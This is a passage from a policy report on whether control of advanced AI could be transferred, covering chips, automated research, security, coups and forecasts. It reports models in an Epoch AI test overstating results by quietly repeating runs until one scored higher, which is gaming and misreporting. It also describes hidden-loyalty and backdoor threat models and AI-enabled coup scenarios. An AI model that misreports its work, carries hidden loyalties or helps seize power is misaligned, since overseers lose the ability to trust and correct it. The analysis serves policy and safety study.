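The state that reserves new chips overtakes the other after about sixteen months. It also doesn't have to break into data centres, though owners would still object to losing chips they had planned to buy. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If it grew at that rate instead, the seized half would shrink to 15% of the total in the first year.

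Individual chips also become outdated. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 more than half, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Old chips keep working, and people will use them while demand exceeds supply. But performance per chip in the largest systems has risen 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, chips that a state seized today would be a quarter as fast as new ones in three years.

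### Chips in other countries

The US government tried a form of rationing abroad in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an export rule that took effect on 19 November, three days after officials filed it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the final user belongs to an American company. They also need one to send such chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant compute is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

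Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States can't easily remove chips already installed in Malaysia, but it can threaten to withhold future shipments. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. These second-hand reports from the first two weeks suggest that a state that controls the supply of compute can change who uses it abroad very quickly, and that lenders respond by financing less of it.

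The rule also formally removed an export control on model weights, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. The US government is giving up this way of controlling models even as it tightens controls on chips.

Countries that host data centres can also claim control over them. Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of five gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and about as much in India, and predicts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold around 11% of compute by the end of the decade. A host government could quickly seize such a site. Like Iran when it nationalised its oil industry in 1951, it would then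 have a working asset but depend on foreign companies for what it needed next.

### How many chips have already gone missing

American law has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded it on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with court cases and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each sells. Together, the two estimates give 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of physical chips is lower because many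 are more powerful than an H100. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's.

Much of this result depends on the assumed detection rate, and nobody knows the true rate. Trade figures offer a partial check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Investigators have documented far less by tracing individual shipments. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million.

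Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). Smuggling has therefore moved some control over AI from the United States to China, without an agreement and without making that control more accountable to the public.

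### Checking where a chip is

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who compared five kinds of check. Only two, physical inspections and a method that times signals, met the team's standards for security and accuracy.

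In the timing method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Smugglers can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but they can't make it seem nearer. Engineers have demonstrated such checks on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, the CSET team never found that inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. The team still recommends a few inspections as a supplement.

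Inspectors can be fooled too. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, prosecutors say the accused used dummy equipment to pass audits.

Timing checks would help most with chips nobody has stolen yet. If a smuggled chip stops responding, officials learn that it is missing but not where it is. They also need staff to follow up, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the American export-control agency's resources as extremely constrained. Rationing all AI compute would be a much larger job for that agency than enforcing export controls.

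### What suppliers could demand of the United States

Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle ask for a share of control, because their place in the chip supply chain lets them slow the growth of American compute. If chip deliveries stopped for a year, the chips already in American data centres would keep working, but the United States would end the year with 40% of the compute it would have had if the recent growth rate had continued.

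Using this power would harm the country that used it. A halt in Taiwan would cut off Taiwan's own income and supplies to nearly every other buyer, including allies, and Taiwan relies on American help for its defence. A smaller threat is more believable, such as a Dutch refusal to service machines unless European governments got access to a model.

China has some leverage as well. It supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and holds about 90% of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. China also can't offer other countries much of an alternative yet, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

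### Easier for one government, harder for everyone else

The US government could reach most of the world's AI compute by sending orders to five American companies. The same concentration leaves others with little compute. If 500 companies in 50 countries owned the same chips, no state could take the majority of them, but hundreds of organisations would already have a share.

Other governments can seize only the hardware in their own territory, although those that supply the chip industry can also bargain. Citizens and universities can neither seize hardware nor bargain, so they would have to persuade the US government to seize it and then share some of it. Once the government had the machines, it would have less need to listen to them.

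Reserving new chips could avoid that second step if the law named the recipients from the start. Nvidia alone accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI compute, so a government could order a few chip designers to send a fixed share of each year's output directly to universities, smaller developers and allied countries. The recipients would need buildings and electricity ready in time, and they would need to own the chips outright, because the government could ask for the return of chips it had only lent.

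## Automated research, security and force

Many of the takeovers described so far depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. OpenAI's staff reversed the dismissal of Sam Altman by threatening to leave, and Aramco kept pumping oil because its engineers stayed. Police and soldiers might have to enforce a lawful seizure, but could refuse to carry out an unlawful one. If AI did all this work, a government could more easily seize a laboratory whose researchers objected, but citizens would find it harder to restrain that government afterwards.

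### What a walkout costs when AI does the research

Researchers can block a takeover by leaving, but only if the laboratory needs them. Hallard's argument about tacit knowledge assumes it does. AI would weaken that argument if it replaced researchers rather than making them more productive.

The table compares two imaginary laboratories. Each has 1,000 researchers and uses AI to do as much work as 10,000 people could do without it. In one, AI makes every researcher ten times as productive. In the other, AI agents do the work of 9,000 people without supervision. A state seizes both laboratories, and 900 researchers resign from each.

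| What AI does | Work before the walkout | Work afterwards | Research speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies each person's work by ten | 10,000 | 1,000 | 32% of the old speed |
| Does 9,000 people's work by itself | 10,000 | 9,100 | 95% of the old speed |

The last column uses a simple model from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Research needs labour and chips for experiments, and the model gives them equal weight. If the number of chips stays the same, research speed is proportional to the square root of labour.

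Both laboratories could truthfully report a tenfold gain from AI, but only the second laboratory's staff have lost their power to block a takeover.

### How much of the research AI already does

HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. But writing code is only one part of research, and more code does not always mean faster progress.

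According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff from the testing organisation METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying the pace of research, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. One of their benchmark estimates fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when they included other developers' models.

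Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep the information from other developers.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be adding to researchers' labour. Models improve through extra computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half of past progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. That takes nine times the labour under the square-root rule. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

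Even if these figures are right, the staff may still be needed. Cotra compares the effect to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes outside, which describes the first laboratory in the table.

Tests of whether AI can do research by itself have had much weaker results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each try to invent a training method with 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

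Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, then mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Newer models still failed to match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data. A state that seized a laboratory but lost its experienced researchers would have trouble spotting such overstated results.

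Other tests also suggest that AI is better at carrying out research than at directing it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents' attempts to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

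OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account of the company's own work. It announced in September that OpenAI had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. By November, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

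A hostile seizure today would therefore still put a laboratory's progress at risk, though perhaps fewer people would have to stay than in 2023. If the new owner needed only 50 researchers with good judgement, it could offer each $20 million, for a total of $1 billion. The same offer to 700 people would cost $14 billion. But each of the 50 would know how much the owner needed them and could hold out for more.

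The new owner would also depend more on chips. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. This reliance on agents shifts bargaining power from staff to whoever supplies computing power, and a state can seize computing power more easily than know-how.

Faster research, however, makes slow legal procedures less useful. If the pace of progress has doubled, as much progress happens during an 18-month licensing case as used to happen in three years.

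Officials may not notice the acceleration in time. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability followed by normal progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building its own successors.) METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. FutureSearch reports that Google lists its two thresholds for automated research as not reached by Gemini 4 Argon.

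In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to keep more of their best systems for internal use, so that their lead grows unseen. They reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most rules on "deploying" AI could be read to cover internal use. They also suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for information about internal systems. This would be easiest to arrange while developers still need outside help with both.

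### Security and the spread of control

Control over AI also spreads without permission when thieves copy a model or researchers take their knowledge to a rival. Better security prevents some of these transfers.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Who might still obtain the weights |
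|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Professional criminals, insiders and states |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Organised crime, insiders and states |
| 3 | Organised crime and insiders | The most capable states |
| 4 | Most operations by the most capable states | Those states, if they make the theft a top priority |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those states | Ideally nobody |

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach the fifth security level, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. As protection improves, the thefts that still succeed will increasingly benefit the most powerful states. At the fourth level, a large intelligence service might still steal a secret model, but a poor country or a university has practically no chance of doing so.

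Developers have mostly aimed for the middle of this range in their published policies. Anthropic meant the stronger protections it adopted in May 2025 to stop organised criminals, but not the most sophisticated state attackers or some insiders. In its 2025 safety framework, Google recommended the third level for models that greatly speed up AI research and the fourth for models that could automate it. A company that assesses its own models against such thresholds also decides when it must strengthen its security.

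AI can help defenders find and repair weaknesses in their systems. It also helps attackers, as Epoch AI's experiment with attacks on Firefox showed. But a leading developer can defend itself with a better model than any a thief can download, so theft should become rarer if the developer uses its lead well. This remains a prediction because developers do not publish complete records of attempted thefts.

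Automated research may prevent more leaks than computer security does. Methods now spread partly because researchers change jobs and talk to each other. If AI agents made most of the discoveries, fewer people would understand them, and a departing employee would have less to pass on. Rival laboratories and open-model developers might then take longer to catch up.

Strong security mostly helps a government that wants to take over a model by law. It reduces the number of stray copies, so the government is more likely to get the only one. But the seized weights may be useless without passwords or encryption keys, which several managers may have to provide together. A transfer law would need to require them to cooperate, and perhaps require a court to hold a spare set of keys in advance.

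### Soldiers, police and officials

Better-protected weights can also leave great power with very few people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country. Today, leaders need many people to carry out their orders, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

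Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways in which AI could remove this check.

- **Loyalty to leaders.** A head of state could insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and designers might not settle what it should do if an order was illegal. A company's chief executive could replace engineers with AI agents that follow any lawful instruction, including some that prepare for a later coup.
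- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone could train an AI system to serve them secretly while it appeared to serve its official owner. If that system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems that the army used.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into other people's systems.

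These dangers reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide a loyalty that less capable auditors would miss.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, an attempt at late redistribution fails. A company has used AI to automate its research and then its factories, and the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly. The chief executive orders the company's robots to build an army of small drones and takes power. The government had a strong legal case, but it acted after the company had acquired forces of its own.

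AI could also help a government abuse powers it already has. Many laws go largely unenforced because officials lack time. With cheap AI labour, a government could investigate every minor offence by its opponents while ignoring its supporters. It would also need fewer civil servants, some of whom might have refused to take part or told the press.

In terms of the earlier theory, all this makes a challenge less likely to succeed, so those in power have less reason to make concessions.

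### How far armies have automated

Armed forces are automating, but they still rely heavily on people. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and no infantry. People steered the machines from a distance and still made the decisions. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, was supposed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years but reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

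American policy has not ruled out going further. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each strike. The dispute over Claude began partly because the Department of War would not accept Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons. This is still far from an army that could hold a capital without human soldiers. But Davidson and his co-authors note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so a partly automated army could already be dangerous.

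### Safeguards, and what a takeover does to them

Forethought recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and design security that even senior executives cannot bypass. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent companies and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to seize power. Finally, it wants many people, including legislators and auditors, to have access to advanced AI for strategy and analysis.

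An obvious objection is that a leader strong enough to stage a coup could first remove the safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors accept this risk, but reply that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that a government cannot change a supplier's contract terms by itself. The second reply fails if the government owns the supplier, because it then controls both parties to the contract. Nationalising one developer would weaken this safeguard, and merging all of them into a state project would remove it.

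Sceptics can also point out that the argument assumes AI far more capable than today's, including robots that can fully replace soldiers, as Forethought itself says. Competition between several developers would make a coup harder too, since each could help expose or resist an attempt by another.

Another objection is that human soldiers have been an unreliable check. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Machines that consistently refused illegal orders might protect a constitution better than officers with ambitions and grudges. But armies have strong reasons to buy machines that obey, and lawyers often disagree about which orders are legal during a constitutional crisis. Whether machines would be a better check therefore depends on what developers and armies train them to do.

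### Whom the model obeys

Two developers have published detailed rules on whether their AI may help people seize power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids it to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution compares Claude to one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically needed. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check them, and whether they are acting openly.

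Under the constitution, Claude should also stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation. Even then, it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, starts from faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Earlier editions ruled out uses such as mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic life. They also ranked instructions by source, placing OpenAI's rules above instructions from business customers and ordinary users. Such a ranking helps a model decide whose instructions to follow in a conversation, but it does not settle who should rank highest once another party holds the weights, because whoever runs the model can write instructions in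 OpenAI's place.

A lawful new owner has a better claim under Anthropic's reasoning. The constitution gives Anthropic the final say over Claude's training because current laws and norms make the company responsible for it, not because the company is especially wise. If Congress lawfully made a public body responsible instead, the same reasoning would favour that body. However, the constitution names Anthropic throughout, and Claude might treat an abrupt change of control as a sign of theft.

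Claude would also struggle to tell a lawful new owner from a thief. It learns about the world mainly from what its operators show it, and a thief could show it a forged court order. Among a million conversations in which someone claimed to be its lawful new owner, perhaps one claim would be true. If Claude believed such claims easily, it would offer no protection against thieves, but if it never believed them, it would refuse to serve even a legitimate government.

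A court and the old owner could each digitally sign a notice of transfer, and the model's software could check their signatures. But a thief who controlled the computers could replace that software, and an owner who opposed the transfer might refuse to sign.

A model's refusal would probably only delay a determined new owner, whether lawful or not. People who run open models can already bypass their safeguards, and Anthropic tells Claude not to resist retraining. A capable team could therefore make the model obey, though this would take time and might reduce the model's quality. The rules protect best against a leader who wants the model's help immediately and has not had time to change it.

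A hidden loyalty would be more dangerous to a lawful owner, because the model would seem to cooperate. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. A government that took over a model could not rule out that it still served its former owner. Forethought recommends giving auditors the training data, the code and a record of changes to the code. A transfer law should require the developer to preserve these from now on and hand them over with the weights, since nobody can reconstruct a missing record after a dispute has begun.

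### Which changes help a transfer

The effects differ according to who is taking control from whom.

| Change | Transfer from a company to a state | Transfer from that state to citizens or other countries | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Helps, because staff have less power to block it, unless the process is slow | Hinders, because the state depends on fewer people | Good that research is faster; weak that AI can replace leading researchers |
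| Better security | Helps, because fewer stray copies exist | Hinders, because fewer models leak | Good on current limits; AI's net effect is a prediction |
| Automated forces | Helps if the state commands them; hinders if the company does | Hinders strongly | Early military use is real; AI-enabled coups are still a theoretical risk |
| Models that refuse to help seize power | May delay a lawful owner | Helps until someone retrains them | Clear published rules; no known test in a real change of ownership |
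| Hidden loyalties | Could defeat the transfer unnoticed | Could defeat it unnoticed | Laboratory demonstrations only |

Research and force will probably not be automated at the same time. AI is already speeding up research, while armies and police forces still consist mostly of people. For a time, a state that seizes a laboratory may not need most of its researchers, but it would still need soldiers and officials, who can refuse unlawful orders. Citizens who want a share of control from the state would have more leverage during that period than after the state had automated its forces.

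## How much time there is: forecasts, expert surveys and simulation games

Governments usually need years to transfer control of a large business or a public resource, while some forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research in 2027. Whether control over powerful AI can be redistributed after it has been built depends partly on which happens first.

### How long five transfers took

The table separates the legal change from the practical handover, because courts and owners often settle the terms long before anything moves.

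| Case | First formal step | Legal change | Practical handover | Years to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Government sues, November 1974 | Settlement, January 1982 | Company splits, January 1984 | 7 and 9 |
| Google search | Government sues, October 2020 | Conduct rules, February 2026 | No data shared by May 2026 | 5 and more than 5½ |
| Incentive auction | FCC proposes it, March 2010 | Auction ends, 2017 | Last stations move, July 2020 | 7 and 10 |
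| Aramco | State buys 25%, 1973 | State owns everything, 1980 | First Saudi chief executive, 1988 | 7 and 15 |
| Intelsat | Conference opens, February 1969 | Permanent agreements, February 1973 | Intelsat manages itself, 1979 | 4 and 10 |

The median time is seven years to the legal change and ten to the practical handover, and neither figure depends on how long Google takes to share its data. Both leave out the time officials spent deciding whether to act. Counting from the promise of 1964 would add more than four years to Intelsat's time.

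Governments can also move much faster. President Wilson took over the railways within days of announcing he would, the Dutch minister's order against Nexperia took effect at once, and TikTok's American business had new owners 21 months after Congress ordered the sale. But Wilson's takeover was temporary, the Dutch order helped split Nexperia in two, and ByteDance still owns TikTok's algorithm. A government can quickly take possession of a business or gain a veto over its decisions, but a lasting transfer of a working business usually takes longer.

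### What the forecasts measure

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

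Sentinel, another forecasting group, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind the same month. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

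Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, his median date for full automation is 2040, meaning he thinks it is as likely to come before then as after.

A superhuman AI researcher would mainly weaken the bargaining power of a laboratory's staff, while full automation would presumably also replace soldiers, police and officials. Citizens who want a share of control from the state would therefore need to secure it some time before full automation.

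### Why the dates are so far apart

Erdil told Patel that his main disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems find ways to do better research with the same chips, and the better AI systems that result find further improvements. The loop might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks there is a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

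A small difference in assumptions can greatly change a forecast date. Suppose the next big improvement in AI takes a year. If each improvement then takes 30% less time than the one before, the first ten take just over three years. If each takes 10% longer because good ideas become harder to find, the first ten take about sixteen years.

The biggest influence on the AI Futures Project's new forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of this by November.

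They then tried several methods. Simple extensions of recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and a later date when they also required the runs to match slower progress in May 2026. The methods roughly agree, but most of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

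### How good the forecasts have been

The AI Futures Project has often changed its forecast dates. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. This large revision came less than three months after the previous forecast, and an antitrust case would hardly have got beyond its first filings in that time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

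The group's best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario that describes AI progress month by month. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the estimate of the pace to about 75%.

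Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

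Eighteen months is a short period for testing forecasts, and forecasters who were right about benchmarks may be wrong about an intelligence explosion, which nobody has observed. Still, a government that had relied on superforecasters would have overestimated how much time it had.

### Which transfers could finish in time

The next table subtracts two durations from each forecast. The first is ten years, the median time for a practical handover in the five cases. The second is two years, slightly longer than the TikTok sale took.

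| Forecast | Date | Latest start for a ten-year transfer | Latest start for a two-year transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2017 | 2025 |
| Sentinel: superhuman AI | 2028 | 2018 | 2026 |
| Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | 2020 | 2028 |
| Erdil: full automation | 2040 | 2030 | 2038 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, even a forced sale that Congress ordered this month would finish after the superhuman researcher arrives. Only emergency powers or rights that a government already held would be fast enough. If Patel's date is right, Congress could still order a sale in time, but a case as slow as AT&T's would finish about five years late. If Erdil's date is right, a government could study the problem for three more years and still complete an ordinary transfer in time.

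None of these dates is an exact deadline for transferring control. A state would still have its courts and police on the day AI became better than people at research, so it may be able to force a transfer after that. But a developer could also gain enough political influence to block a transfer before then.

Erdil's forecast is also less reassuring than its median suggests. According to Patel, Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If half of such explosions made a transfer of control impossible, the risk of losing the opportunity would be about 5% a year on Erdil's figure and at least 13% on Kokotajlo's.

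With the invented figures used earlier, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the annual risk is below 8%. A government should therefore wait if it believes Erdil and act now if it believes Kokotajlo. But if it thought every such explosion would rule out a transfer, Erdil's figure would give a risk of about 10% a year, and the government should act now whichever of the two it believes.

### What 272 experts said about concentrated power

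Asking more people might reduce the dependence on a few forecasters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

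Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 80 of them listed power centralisation among their subjects. The study defined it as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI. For each risk, experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%.

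| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 17% | 7% |

Experts expected countermeasures to remove about two fifths of the catastrophic risk from concentrated power, compared with nearly three fifths of the risk from racing. This fits the view that power is hard to redistribute once a few organisations have it. But different experts rated the two risks, and they had to imagine the countermeasures themselves.

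When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks came higher, at 26.8%.

The 18% covers any "catastrophic" outcome, not just a permanent seizure of power. Authoritarian lock-in counted, but so did more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion. A stock market crash could cause such a loss without changing who controls AI. The panel may also have been unusually worried, since people who study a risk tend to give higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But it answered before the advances of 2026.

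The study did not ask how long a break-up or a nationalisation would take. One anonymous expert explained a high rating by saying, "Antitrust moves slowly, so probabilities stay non-trivial over five years". The same expert expected countermeasures to target safety rather than competition. This is one person's reasoning, though the AT&T and Google cases support it.

Another survey covered a smaller government intervention, restricting an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would do this by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028. Governments are presumably even less likely to take over an AI developer by then.

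### What simulation games can add

In a simulation game, people play governments and AI companies and decide how to respond as the technology advances. The best-known example is Intelligence Rising. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, based on facilitators' experience of running 43 of these games over four years. In the games, races between players often made the situation less stable. Players made international agreements but struggled to keep them, and company and national interests were hard to reconcile.

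The analysis describes recurring patterns that facilitators noticed, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often, or at what stage, players nationalise a company. Even if an exact count showed that players had nationalised a developer in 20 of the 43 games, chance alone would mean the underlying rate could be anywhere from about a third to three fifths. The games also shared rules and facilitators, so they were not 43 independent tests.

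*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 war games. In the scenario, the White House sets up a joint oversight committee with the leading developer in October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals that its AI may be misaligned. Officials consider replacing the company's chief executive with someone they trust, but give up after employees protest. This resembles what happened at OpenAI in 2023, which the writers knew about, so the episode shows what they found plausible and is not independent evidence.

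Games can also make late transfers look easier than they would be. A player can announce a nationalisation and the facilitator can rule that it works, while a real government would face years of lawsuits, resignations and foreign retaliation. Players also don't risk their money or careers. Games are more useful for finding problems that planners have overlooked, such as who would hold the passwords after a takeover.

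### Whether voters would demand it

A transfer also needs political support, and in spring 2026 few American voters treated AI as a priority. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May, describes a Fox News poll that let people name the country's most important issue in their own words. At most 1% named AI. Another survey found that AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue in January, though it was still outside the top twenty.

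These questions measured priorities, and a voter who cares most about prices might still support public ownership of AI companies. Polls on regulation are not much better evidence. According to the essay, voters of both parties favour regulating AI when asked in broad terms, but Democrats want considerably more economic intervention than Republicans when asked about specifics. Someone who supports government regulation of AI might well oppose the government owning half of OpenAI. Pollsters would get more useful evidence by asking about that stake directly and stating what it would cost and who would appoint the directors.

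The essay predicts a real backlash only if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. It says the threshold is a guess. Economists in a survey it cites expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even with rapid AI progress, which might barely reach that threshold. If both their forecast and the AI Futures Project's dates are right, AI could overtake the best researchers years before voters demand control over it.

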